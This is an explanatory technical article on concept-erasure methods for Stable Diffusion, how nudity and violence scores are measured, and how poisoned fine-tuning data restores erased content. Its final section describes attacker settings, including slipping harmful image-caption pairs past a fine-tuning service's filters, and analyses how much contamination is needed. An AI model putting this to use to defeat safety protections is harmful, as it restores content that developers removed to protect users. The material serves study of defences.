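# Poisoned fine-tuning data and the return of erased nudity and violence in image generators

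## Image generators, fine-tuning and how unsafe output is measured

Text-to-image diffusion models are neural networks that turn a written description into a picture. The best-known family, Stable Diffusion, has open weights, which anyone may download, run and train further. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) reports that its developers trained it on more than two billion captioned images from the web, without removing those that the dataset's compilers had marked as potentially inappropriate. The model can therefore produce nudity and violence, sometimes for prompts that ask for neither. One remedy is concept erasure, in which a developer changes the trained weights so that the model no longer produces a chosen kind of content. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, can undo the erasure.

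Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model, and then briefly trained the resulting model on harmful images. With one erasure method, the share of test images that showed nudity rose from 6 percent to 56 percent in 100 training steps. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, found that erased content also returned when they mixed harmful images into ordinary fine-tuning data. A harmful image-caption pair in such a mixture is a poisoned sample if someone added it to change the model's behaviour. The contamination ratio is the share of pairs in the set that are harmful.

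### From noise to picture

Training begins by spoiling pictures. Write $x$ for a training image, as a long list of numbers. The training program mixes it with random noise:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a list of the same length, with each entry drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The noise level $t$ is a whole number from 1 to $T$, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as $t$ grows. For example, when $\bar\alpha_t = 0.25$, the picture is multiplied by 0.5 and the noise by about 0.87. At $t = T$, almost nothing of the picture remains.

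The network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption, and outputs an estimate of the noise. Its training objective is the average squared error of that estimate:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\sim D,\;\epsilon,\;t}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

$\theta$ is the set of all the network's weights, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network with those weights. $D$ is the training set of pairs, each with an image $x$ and a caption $c$. The squared double bars sum the squared differences over all entries, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over random pairs, noise and noise levels. The target is all the noise in $x_t$, not just the noise added in the last step, as the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) points out. Another textbook, *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), compares the network to a "noise detective".

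Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel proposed this simplified loss in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020). They started from a formula that gives each noise level its own weight, then dropped the weights. As a result, training puts less emphasis on nearly clean images and more on noisier ones, which are harder to denoise.

The training loss has no term for what a picture shows. The network learns to draw a battlefield by the same process as a teapot, so there is no reason to expect it to store harmful material separately.

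To make a new picture, the sampling program starts from pure noise, runs the network, subtracts part of the predicted noise and repeats, typically around fifty times. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image (a "latent"), which a separate decoder then turns into pixels.

The caption enters through cross-attention. A text encoder first turns the prompt into a row of vectors, one per token, a token being a word or a piece of one. At many layers inside the image network, a cross-attention layer then computes how well each position in the picture matches each token:

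$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V,\qquad Q=hW_Q,\quad K=uW_K,\quad V=uW_V$$

The matrix $h$ holds the image features, one row per position, and $u$ holds the token vectors. $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned weights, and $d$ is the length of a row of $Q$ or $K$. The softmax turns each position's matches into positive numbers that add up to 1, so each position receives a weighted average of the rows of $V$. Where the match with "dog" is strong, most of that average comes from the row for "dog". Much of the link between a word and its appearance therefore depends on $W_K$ and $W_V$, which is why some erasure methods edit only those two matrices.

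Conditioning of this kind tends to follow the prompt rather loosely, and classifier-free guidance strengthens it. During training the program deletes the caption from a random share of the examples, so that one network learns to predict noise both with and without a prompt. At generation time it makes both predictions and extrapolates from one through the other:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)+s\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\bigr]$$

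Here $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt and $s$ is the guidance scale. At $s=1$ the formula gives the ordinary prediction with the prompt. Larger values push the prediction further in the direction the prompt was already moving it; Schramowski and colleagues give the usual range as up to 20. Their technique adds a term that pushes the prediction away from a written list of unwanted subjects. Because this leaves the weights unchanged, a user who runs the model at home can remove the protection by changing the code, as Chen, Chen and colleagues observe in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025). Putting the protection into the weights is appealing because changing a single line of code can't switch it off.

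### Fine-tuning, in full and with LoRA

Fine-tuning normally keeps the loss and replaces $D$ with a smaller dataset. People do it because the base model cannot draw what they want, such as a particular face or an artist's style that was too rare in the original data. The datasets in Li and colleagues' experiments, for example, included pictures of a dog, Pokémon, paintings and faces. A small reference set and a short training run are usually enough, and platforms now offer fine-tuning as a service.

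The work proceeds in training steps. For each step the program takes a batch, meaning a handful of image-caption pairs, and draws a noise level at random for each image in it, a practice that *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021) traces to Ho and his co-authors. It computes the average loss over the batch and moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L_B(\theta)$$

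$L_B$ is the loss on the batch, $\nabla_\theta L_B$ is its gradient (a list of slopes, one for each weight), and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the move. Practical optimisers refine this rule without changing the idea. An image determines the whole move in a batch of one, but supplies only an eighth of the average in a batch of eight. By default, Li and colleagues fine-tuned for 200 steps on batches of one, so their training used 200 images in all, counting repeats, while the original model was trained on billions of pairs.

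Full fine-tuning moves every weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on. For a weight matrix $W$ it learns two thin matrices, $B$ with $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows, and the network then computes with

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is 768 by 768, it holds 589,824 numbers. With $r=4$ the add-on holds 6,144, about one percent as many. The add-on fits in a small file that its maker can share separately and that a user can attach or detach. It can still change $W$ a lot, because a low rank restricts the form of the correction $BA$ but not how large the values in it can be.

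### Counting unsafe images

Researchers score a model by generating many pictures from a fixed list of risky prompts and running a detector on the pictures. The usual list is I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), which Schramowski and colleagues published with their guidance technique. They searched Lexica, a site that stores Stable Diffusion pictures with their prompts, for 26 keywords and phrases, and collected the prompts of the top 250 images for each. Removing duplicates left 4,703 prompts in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. The search matched keywords against pictures, so the prompts often look innocent. An automatic toxicity scorer marked only 1.5 percent of them as toxic, so a filter for bad words would let nearly all of them through.

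The inappropriate rate is the share of the resulting images that the detector marks as harmful. For $N$ images $y_1,\dots,y_N$,

$$\mathrm{IR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\,[\,q(y_i)\ge\tau\,]$$

where $q$ is the detector's score, $\tau$ is the threshold, and the bracket counts 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A researcher can raise the rate by lowering $\tau$, with no change to the model at all.

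The standard detector for nudity is NudeNet, which looks for exposed body parts. Researchers must choose which parts to count and how confident the detector must be. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) counts eight kinds of body part at a confidence threshold of 0.6 and reports 646 detections for the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4, of which 342 are feet, bellies and armpits. The 646 detections are a total and not a rate, since one picture can contribute several.

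Researchers use Q16 to detect unsafe content other than nudity. It is named after question 16 of a standard questionnaire for documenting datasets, which asks whether the data might be offensive, insulting or threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety. Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, built the detector from CLIP, a network that places images and texts in a shared space so that a program can measure how close they are. They left CLIP's weights unchanged and tuned two points in that space, one for acceptable images and one for inappropriate ones, using a collection of photographs that 2,716 people had rated from immoral to moral. Images with an average rating below 2.5 on the five-point scale served as the inappropriate examples. The detector is right about 96 percent of the time on photographs from the same collection.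 However, the collection contains almost no explicit nudity, so Q16 detects nudity poorly. Schramowski and colleagues therefore ran both Q16 and NudeNet and counted an image as inappropriate if either one flagged it.

Chen and colleagues had three experts label 8,015 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The detector NudeNet matched the experts' verdict on nudity for 81.8 percent of the images. Only 16 percent of the images showed nudity, so a detector that never marked anything would have done better, matching on 84 percent.

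With this many free choices, the same model collects very different scores. All the figures below describe the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Source | Prompts | Who or what judged | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schramowski and colleagues | All of I2P | Q16 or NudeNet (genitalia only) | 39% |
| Kumar and colleagues | All of I2P | Q16 alone | 48.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | All of I2P | Three experts, nudity only | 15.5% |
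| Li and colleagues | Sexual subset of I2P | NudeNet | 36.0% |
| Li and colleagues | Sexual subset of another prompt set | A different trained classifier | 18.5% |
| Gao and colleagues | Nudity subset of I2P | Nudity detector | 97.2% |

The 97.2 percent comes from a subset on which the original model almost always produces nudity. The subset is probably small, because the scores in that experiment all fit fractions of 142. At that size, a single image changes the score by 0.7 points. For an erased model, scoring 6 percent on this subset is very different from scoring 6 percent on the whole of I2P.

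In the first two rows, the either-or rule gave 39 percent and Q16 alone gave 48.9 percent. Counting an image "if either detector marks it" can't give a lower rate than Q16 alone if the images and the classifier are the same, so something besides the counting rule must differ. The image generation settings, such as the guidance scale, may differ. The two papers may also have used different versions of Q16, because its developers switched their public code to a larger version of CLIP after submitting their paper.

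The ranking of two models can depend on the detector. Kumar and colleagues trained two variants of their safety method. The first did worse than the second on NudeNet, with 31 detections against 15, but much better on Q16, with 18 percent flagged against 33 percent.

These measures can still be trusted for comparing models within one paper, where the prompts, detector and threshold stay the same. Chen and colleagues make this comparison with the erasure proportion, $(N_0-N)/N_0$, where $N_0$ is the number of unsafe images from the original model and $N$ is the number from the erased one. A value of 1 means that no unsafe images remain, and a negative value means that the erased model produced more of them than the original.

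A broken model can score very well on safety, because a network that outputs only coloured static has an inappropriate rate of zero. Papers therefore report image quality alongside safety, most often using FID and the CLIP score. FID measures how far the generated images as a group lie from real photographs (lower is better), and the CLIP score measures how well each image fits its prompt (higher is better).

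### Why violence is harder to score than nudity

NudeNet detects nudity using a list of body parts. Some entries, such as armpits, are debatable, but a person can check each one against the picture. Violence has no such list because it depends on how the people and objects in a picture interact. A kitchen knife, for example, looks much the same in a violent scene as in a harmless one.

The I2P category has the same problem, since its keywords for violence include "suffering" and "humiliation", neither of which requires physical violence. When Chen and colleagues checked the list by hand, they found enough inconsistent labels to redo the annotation. They also found that themes overlap. Blood, for example, belongs under violence but reads as horror in a scene without a fight. Vagueness also makes automatic detectors disagree, as their horror labels show. Of the images that the experts had marked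 as horror, one detector found 16 percent, a second 48 percent and a third 95 percent.

Q16 has always flagged more than violence. When its makers ran it over ImageNet, a standard collection of object photographs, it marked about 40,500 images. The largest groups were gas masks, guillotines and revolvers, but it also marked several hundred ticks and spiders. The makers had by then moved the cut-off for a bad example from 2.5 to 1.5, and the results depend on where they set it. The detector also reproduces the moral judgements of the people who took part in the rating studies, which took place in the United States.

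Schramowski and colleagues roughly estimate their combined detector's false alarm rate from the share of images it still flags under their strongest safety setting. That share is 14 percent for the violence prompts and 6 percent for the sexual ones. For the unmodified model, the detector flags 43 and 35 percent of images on the same prompts. By that estimate, false alarms could make up about a third of the unmodified model's flagged images for the violence prompts and a sixth for the sexual ones.

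Partly for these reasons, there is more evidence on sexual content than on violence. Li and colleagues limited their main comparison to sexual content because most of the earlier methods address only that, and many have no version for other content. When a paper does report a violence score, a change of a few points could reflect gloomier pictures or more gas masks. A rise from near the false-alarm level back to the original model's score is much harder to explain that way.

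## How erasure methods change a model

A developer who wants to erase nudity starts from a finished model and has two choices to make: what the network should predict when a prompt calls for nudity, and which weights to change. Gao and colleagues write the general aim as a sum of two losses:

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)+\lambda\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first loss is low when the model no longer produces the unwanted content. The second, the retain term, is low when the model does everything else as before, and $\lambda$ sets how much this term counts. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kim and Qi (2025) separate methods that reach the new weights through many small training steps from methods that solve an equation for them in a single step.

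### Training towards a different prediction

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, proposed Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which turns classifier-free guidance against the concept. The method uses two copies of the model. One copy, with weights $\theta^*$, stays frozen while the other trains. At each step the training copy generates a half-finished image from the concept's name $c$. The frozen copy then predicts the noise in that image twice, with the name and with the empty prompt, and the program combines the two predictions into a target:

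$$\epsilon_{\text{ESD}}=\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t,\varnothing)-\kappa\,\bigl[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t,\varnothing)\bigr]$$

Training shrinks the squared distance between this target and the training copy's prediction for $c$. $\kappa$ is the strength of the erasure. Suppose that, for one entry of the noise, the frozen copy predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.8 with the concept's name. With $\kappa = 1$, the target is $0.2-(0.8-0.2)=-0.4$, so the training copy learns to lower its prediction by 0.6 when given the name, instead of raising it by that amount.

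The formula comes from a target distribution that divides each image's original probability by $P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^\kappa$, where $P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)$ is the probability that the concept's name fits the image, so images that fit the name well become rare. The method needs no image dataset because the model generates its own training examples. A run takes 1,000 steps of one image each.

ESD has two variants. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention weights, through which the prompt enters the image network, and ESD-u trains all the network's other weights. Gandikota and colleagues recommended ESD-u for nudity because the model often produces nudity from prompts that never mention it. They also described the edited weights as safe to distribute, but later fine-tuning experiments contradict this.

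Safe self-distillation (SDD) has a milder target. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Safe Self-Distillation of Internet-Scale Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, train the model to react to the concept's name as if there were no prompt:

$$L_{\text{SDD}}=\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\mathrm{sg}\,[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)]\rVert_2^2$$

The symbol sg (stop-gradient) means that the program treats the second prediction as a fixed target, which is 0.2 in the example above. Training moves the first prediction towards this target by updating only the cross-attention weights.

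The difference between the targets grows at generation time, when guidance multiplies the effect of the prompt. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the original model's combined prediction is $0.2+7.5\times0.6=4.7$. If the prediction without a prompt stays at 0.2, the ESD model gives $-4.3$ and the SDD model still gives 0.2. The concept's name therefore has no effect on the prediction of an SDD model that has fully met its target, whatever the guidance scale. In an ESD model, the name shifts the prediction away from the concept by as much as it shifted the original model's prediction towards it.

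Kim and colleagues tested the methods on Stable Diffusion with 5,000 images generated from short prompts that followed one template. Nudity appeared in 74 percent of the original model's images, 43 percent with ESD-u, 14 percent with ESD-x and 1.7 percent with SDD. ESD-x removed more nudity than ESD-u, contrary to the advice of ESD's inventors. Kumar and colleagues list the opposite result on I2P, with 312 detected body parts for ESD-x and 121 for ESD-u. The results probably differ because every prompt in the first test contained the same suggestive word, which an edit to cross-attention can target, while many I2P prompts contain no such word. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) also found that SDD removed more nudity than ESD-x, although both train the same layers, and attributed the difference to ESD's training target, which pushes the model away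 from the erased concept.

### Solving for the new weights

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, do without training steps altogether. Their method, UCE, edits only the cross-attention matrices that turn token vectors into keys and values. Let $W_0$ be one such matrix, $e$ the text vector of a concept to erase, $g$ the vector of its replacement and $p$ the vector of a concept to keep. In the form that later papers use, the new matrix $W$ minimises

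$$\sum_e\lVert We-W_0g\rVert^2+\lambda_1\sum_p\lVert Wp-W_0p\rVert^2+\lambda_2\lVert W-W_0\rVert^2$$

The first term makes the erased name act like its replacement, which for nudity is the empty prompt. The second holds the outputs for the kept concepts in place, and the third holds the whole matrix near its old values. All three are squares of expressions linear in $W$, so setting the derivative to zero gives the answer directly:

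$$W=W_0\Bigl(\sum_e ge^\top+\lambda_1\sum_p pp^\top+\lambda_2I\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_e ee^\top+\lambda_1\sum_p pp^\top+\lambda_2I\Bigr)^{-1}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. *Empty SPACE* (2026) points out that the third term also guarantees that the inverse exists. Without that term, the matrix would not be invertible, because a few concept vectors cannot span a space of several hundred dimensions. The edit takes less than a minute.

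The simplest case shows what the edit does. With one erased concept, a vector $e$ of length 1 and no kept concepts, the solution reduces to

$$W=W_0+\frac{1}{1+\lambda_2}\,W_0(g-e)e^\top$$

At $\lambda_2=0.1$, the output for the erased name moves 91 percent of the way to the replacement's output. The output for any other token vector moves in proportion to the vector's overlap with $e$, and doesn't move at all if the vector is at right angles to $e$. This protects unrelated words, but it also protects an indirect phrase for the erased concept if the phrase's vector has little overlap with $e$. The correction is one column times one row, so it has rank one, the same as the smallest possible LoRA add-on.

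Many edits made at once interfere with each other. The original model's FID on ordinary captions was 14.5. It rose to 15.1 after UCE had erased 100 artists' styles, and to 72.4 after 500.

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, showed how much a single edit can miss. When they gave a UCE-edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 the word "nudity", it drew landscapes and other unrelated pictures. They then looked for a text vector $v$ that would produce nearly the same keys and values in the edited model as the concept's own vector had produced in the original:

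$$\min_v\;\sum_i\lVert W_iv-W_{0,i}\,e\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert v\rVert^2$$

The sum runs over all the edited matrices, and this problem also has an exact solution. The vector $v$ brought the nude images back. The method, RECE, therefore erases $v$ with the same kind of edit, finds the next such vector and repeats, for three rounds in the case of nudity. The whole process takes about three seconds. RECE penalises the length of $v$ because erasing the unpenalised vectors ruined images of unrelated subjects. On I2P, the number of detected body parts fell from 186 with UCE to 66 with RECE.

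MACE (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combines equations of this kind with LoRA. It builds on the observation that a text encoder mixes information from the words of a prompt, so the words near a concept also carry traces of it. When the researchers replaced the vector for "puppy" with the vector for the end-of-prompt marker, the model could still draw a puppy.

MACE first uses a closed-form edit to remove the traces that a concept leaves in the neighbouring words of a prompt. The edit gives those words the keys and values they would have if a neutral word replaced the concept.

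Next, MACE trains a separate LoRA add-on for each concept, using eight pictures of the concept that Stable Diffusion 1.4 itself generates. A segmentation network outlines the concept in each picture, and training reduces the attention from positions inside the outline to the concept's tokens. Training concentrates on lower noise levels because at high noise the network determines only a rough layout, which many subjects share. Changes there would damage images of other subjects.

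Last, MACE merges the add-ons by solving one more least-squares problem, to make the merged matrix's output for each concept match the output of that concept's own add-on. Averaging the add-ons instead makes them interfere with each other. With the least-squares merge, Lu and colleagues erased up to 100 concepts at once.

### Learning from the images to forget

Gradient ascent is ordinary fine-tuning with the sign reversed. The program computes the diffusion loss on a set $D_f$ of harmful images and moves the weights so as to raise it:

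$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta;D_f)$$

This training raises a squared error, which has no upper limit, so it has no natural end point. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tried it on a small diffusion model that draws tiny pictures in ten classes. When the model was trained to forget airplanes, its pictures of other classes deteriorated as well.

SalUn uses the gradient of the loss on the images to forget only to choose which weights to train. A large gradient means that a slight change in that weight has a large effect on the loss. SalUn computes the gradient once, at the original weights, then trains the half of the weights where it is largest and leaves the rest unchanged. Training matches the model's prediction for the unwanted concept to its prediction for a different concept on the same noisy image, and a retain term adds the ordinary diffusion loss on harmless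 images. When the researchers chose a random half of the weights instead, a small model produced noisy images and drew some of the other classes badly.

*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024) introduces AdvUnlearn, which adds adversarial training to concept erasure. An inner search looks for a changed prompt that makes the current model produce the concept again, and an outer step trains the model to erase the concept for that prompt too. The outer step's objective builds on ESD's, according to *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025). Erasure worked best when the developers trained only the text encoder, not the image network. The same hardened encoder can then be used in several diffusion models. But because the image network keeps all its original weights, a user can restore the original model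 by putting the original encoder back.

SafeGen also builds its protection into the model instead of screening prompts. In tests reported in *SafeGuider* (2025), SafeGen produced an image for every harmless prompt, while one open-source prompt filter let through only 27 percent of them in one test set and 52 percent in another. SafeGen removed between 59 and 92 percent of the nudity, depending on the set of adversarial prompts.

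### The retain term

Without some restraint, the easiest way for a model to stop drawing nudity is to stop drawing people, or anything at all. The retain term penalises this. In SalUn it is the diffusion loss on harmless images, and in UCE it is the two penalties on changed outputs and changed weights. AdvUnlearn penalises differences from the original model on a list of harmless prompts. Its developers added this penalty after adversarial training had badly hurt image quality.

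In their basic form, ESD and SDD have no such term and limit the damage in other ways. ESD-x limits which weights can change. SDD keeps a slow-moving average of the weights during training and uses that average as the final model. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the averaged weights preserved image quality much better than the directly trained weights, which lost it quickly.

The retain term keeps the erased model close to the original because the original already satisfies it. At the old weights, UCE's two penalties are exactly zero, and the diffusion loss on harmless images is about as low as pretraining could make it. Only the forget term pushes the weights away, and the retain term rises with any move that disturbs other abilities. Take a single weight that starts at 1, with a forget term that is lowest at 0:

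$$\min_w\; w^2+\lambda(w-1)^2\quad\Rightarrow\quad w=\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda=1$ the weight stops halfway, at 0.5, and with $\lambda=4$ it stops at 0.8. A real network can change much more freely, because changes in some directions hardly affect its output on the retained prompts. It still ends up near its starting point and keeps most of its knowledge of skin and bodies. Gao and colleagues suspect that this knowledge helps the erased content return.

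A retain term protects only what its examples cover. Chen and colleagues found that SalUn, despite having a retain term, removed harmless body parts such as feet and bellies more thoroughly than sexual ones, by 6.4 percentage points. They suggest that SalUn comes to link the whole human body with nudity because it learns from unsafe pictures. Kumar and colleagues found that on Stable Diffusion 1.4, SalUn raised FID on ordinary captions from 37.4 to 71.0, while UCE left it almost unchanged.

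Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models*, replace the penalty with a strict rule. They record the outputs of the cross-attention layers while Stable Diffusion 1.5 draws the unwanted concept and the concepts to keep, and find the main directions of each group. With $P_F$ and $P_R$ as the projections onto the two sets of directions, they multiply the key and value matrices by

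$$E=I-P_F(I-P_R)$$

Any vector that lies wholly in the directions to keep passes through $E$ unchanged. Erasing artistic styles this way lowered the retention score for other styles only from 0.64 to 0.60. Erasing unsafe content, with no examples to keep, lowered retention from 0.61 to 0.40. The two scores measure slightly different things, but one would expect a larger drop without examples to keep.

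### Erasure scores before any further training

In the table below, the detections come from Kumar and colleagues (2026) and the percentages from Chen and colleagues (2025), all for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The percentages are erasure proportions, so higher is better. A dash means that source's comparison did not include the method.

| Method | Body parts detected, all of I2P | Unsafe images removed, three themes erased together | Nudity removed, adversarial prompts | Violence removed, adversarial prompts |
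|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 646 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ESD-x | 312 | 7.9% | 10.9% | 18.4% |
| ESD-u | 121 | 5.4% | 44.3% | 14.9% |
| UCE | 182 | 26.1% | 49.5% | 48.5% |
| MACE | 109 | 33.5% | 91.9% | 91.7% |
| RECE | 66 | – | – | – |
| SalUn | – | 64.0% | 73.7% | 54.2% |
| AdvUnlearn | 23 | 70.6% | 92.1% | 99.7% |

In the first column, the entries for the unmodified model, ESD-u and RECE all match those in Gong and colleagues' 2024 table, so they are almost certainly copies.

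ESD-u appears to work fairly well in the first column but barely at all in the second because the tasks differ. For the second column, Chen and colleagues had each method erase nudity, violence and horror together, using fourteen keywords. They think ESD does worse here because its settings need tuning for each concept. Another possible reason, which Kim and colleagues gave in 2023, is that when the target pushes away from several concepts at once, the pushes can partly cancel. On one of Chen and colleagues' four prompt sets, both ESD variants produced slightly more unsafe images than the original model. *Introspective Attention Modulation for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) also reports more unsafe images with ESD than with the original model, and only a marginal improvement with UCE.

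The adversarial prompts come from a tool that rewrites requests to get past safety measures, and each method erased only one theme at a time for that test. AdvUnlearn ranks first on both themes but takes the longest to train of the fine-tuning methods. MACE is close behind on nudity, but this may be partly because it no longer draws what the prompt describes. Its images match ordinary captions far less well than ESD-u's, with a CLIP score of 16.4 against 24.7, and its FID is also worse, at 51 against 18.

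Moon and colleagues' figures for Stable Diffusion 1.5 follow the same pattern. The unmodified model produced nudity for 37.7 percent of their test prompts, compared with 19.6 percent after UCE, 15.2 percent after ESD, 6.0 percent after MACE and 1.6 percent after their own edit. With adversarial prompts, UCE's rate rose to 42.7 percent and MACE's to 9.6 percent.

Erasure is less effective against violence on ordinary prompts. On I2P's violence prompts, Kumar and colleagues report a Q16 inappropriate rate of 46.3 percent for the unmodified model, 35.1 percent for ESD-u and 34.1 percent for UCE. Both methods leave the rate at roughly three quarters of its original level, although some of the flagged images are surely false alarms.

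Some of these methods carry over to newer generators better than others. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that UCE fits any model with linear projections in its cross-attention, while MACE depends on the step-by-step denoising of diffusion models. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) found ESD incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3, which generates images by a related process called flow matching. *Mosaic* (2026) had to adapt MACE's merging step to run it on a flow-based model built from transformer layers. Moon and colleagues applied their edit to two larger models, SDXL and FLUX.1-dev, and report that its advantages carry over.

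## How poisoned data enters a fine-tuning job and what it does there

Those scores all describe models that had no further training after the erasure. Anyone who can influence a later fine-tuning run may be able to change the scores, and how much they must hide depends on what they control.

### Three attackers

An attacker can plant harmful image-caption pairs where someone else will collect them, such as on a public website. *Erased but Not Forgotten* (Braun, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) assumes such an attacker in one of its experiments. This attacker controls a few pairs but not the rest of the dataset, the contamination ratio or the training settings. The pairs have to look unremarkable to whoever collects and filters the data. The change in the finished model must also go unnoticed, at least until the model's owner has put it to use.

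A customer uploads a whole dataset to a company that fine-tunes its own model on request and keeps the weights private. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) note in *Safety Alignment Backfires* that such companies use data filters to keep harmful material out. The customer chooses every image-caption pair and therefore sets the contamination ratio, but must hide the harmful pairs from the company among ordinary ones. The company also runs the resulting model, so it can check the model's outputs as well as the uploaded data.

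An attacker who has downloaded an open-weight model can train it at home. Nobody inspects the data, so the training set can be openly explicit, and adding ordinary pictures would only slow the work down. *GIFT* (2025) and *Patronus* (2025) each propose a defence against this attacker, and *Patronus* simulates the attacker with a sexually explicit training set.

Li and colleagues point out that unsafe pictures may also get into a fine-tuning set by accident, as when a hobbyist downloads images in bulk. The training program handles the pairs the same way whether or not an attacker planted them.

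### What a harmful pair does during training

The program shuffles all the pairs together and draws batches at random, with no record of which pairs are harmful. Since the training loss is an average over pairs, it splits into two parts:

$$L_{\text{mix}}(\theta)=(1-\rho)\,L_o(\theta)+\rho\,L_h(\theta)$$

$L_o$ is the average loss on the ordinary pairs, $L_h$ is the average loss on the harmful ones, and $\rho$ is the contamination ratio. In a run of 200 steps with a batch size of one and $\rho=0.2$, about 40 steps use a harmful pair.

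In such a step, more than one training image could lie behind the noisy picture that the network receives, so the best possible prediction is an average of the noise over those images. Call that average $\bar\epsilon$. Over many draws, the expected loss at this noisy picture is

$$\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\bar\epsilon\,\rVert_2^2+V$$

where $V$ is the scatter of the true noise around its average, which doesn't depend on the weights. Training can therefore reduce the loss only by moving the prediction towards $\bar\epsilon$. The original model had already minimised the same loss on data that included images of this kind, so its prediction was probably close to $\bar\epsilon$. Erasure moved the prediction away from there, and the harmful pair moves it back.

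In the earlier example, the original model predicted 0.8 for one entry of the noise when given the concept's name. ESD trains the model to predict $-0.4$ instead, and SDD trains it to predict 0.2. If $\bar\epsilon$ is about 0.8 for that entry, the error is 1.2 after ESD and 0.6 after SDD. The slope of a squared error is proportional to the error, so the pull toward 0.8 starts out twice as strong after ESD. In both models, it weakens as the prediction approaches 0.8. But an ESD model won't necessarily relearn the concept twice as fast, because training can only change predictions through the weights, and some changes in prediction are easier to reach than others.

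The harmful pairs also need to change the weights that hold the protection. Standard fine-tuning scripts train the image network, but AdvUnlearn puts its protection in the text encoder. Li and colleagues therefore trained the encoder as well when they tested AdvUnlearn, to measure the worst case for each method.

### Why the ordinary pairs may not help

One might expect a large majority of harmless pictures to cancel out a few harmful ones. Let $g_o$ and $g_h$ be the gradients of $L_o$ and $L_h$. One small training step on the mixed loss changes the harmful loss by about

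$$\Delta L_h\approx-\eta\left[\rho\,\lVert g_h\rVert^2+(1-\rho)\,g_h^\top g_o\right]$$

The first term in the bracket is never negative, so the harmful pairs by themselves always lower the harmful loss, which means that the model gets better at predicting the noise in harmful images. The effect of the ordinary pairs depends on the angle between the two gradients. At a right angle, the second term is zero and the ordinary pairs only dilute the harmful ones. At a smaller angle they speed up the relearning. To stop it, they need

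$$\cos(g_h,g_o)\le-\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert g_h\rVert}{\lVert g_o\rVert}$$

With $\rho=0.2$ and gradients of equal length, the cosine would have to be $-0.25$ or lower. If the harmful gradient is three times as long, the cosine would have to be $-0.75$ or lower. The harmful gradient may well be longer at the start of training, because erasure deliberately made the model's predictions bad for these images, while the retain term kept its other predictions good.

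There is little reason to expect such strong opposition between the gradients of ordinary and harmful pairs. An ordinary portrait and a nude share skin, faces and bodies, so learning to draw one could easily help with the other. Kim, Choi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless Pokémon pictures alone usually weakened the erasure, though the share of unsafe images fell slightly in one set-up. Gao and colleagues use the same product of gradients in their defence. They train the erased model until the two gradients point in opposing directions, so that relearning nudity damages the model's harmless abilities. This training would be less necessary if ordinary pairs already opposed harmful ones.

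The ratio may also affect the speed of training more than its final result. If a caption occurs only with harmful images, the loss on ordinary images doesn't constrain the network's prediction for that caption. A sufficiently flexible network could then fit both sets of images, and would relearn the erased content at any ratio above zero if training ran long enough. The ratio still matters in practice because fine-tuning runs are short and real networks share weights between subjects.

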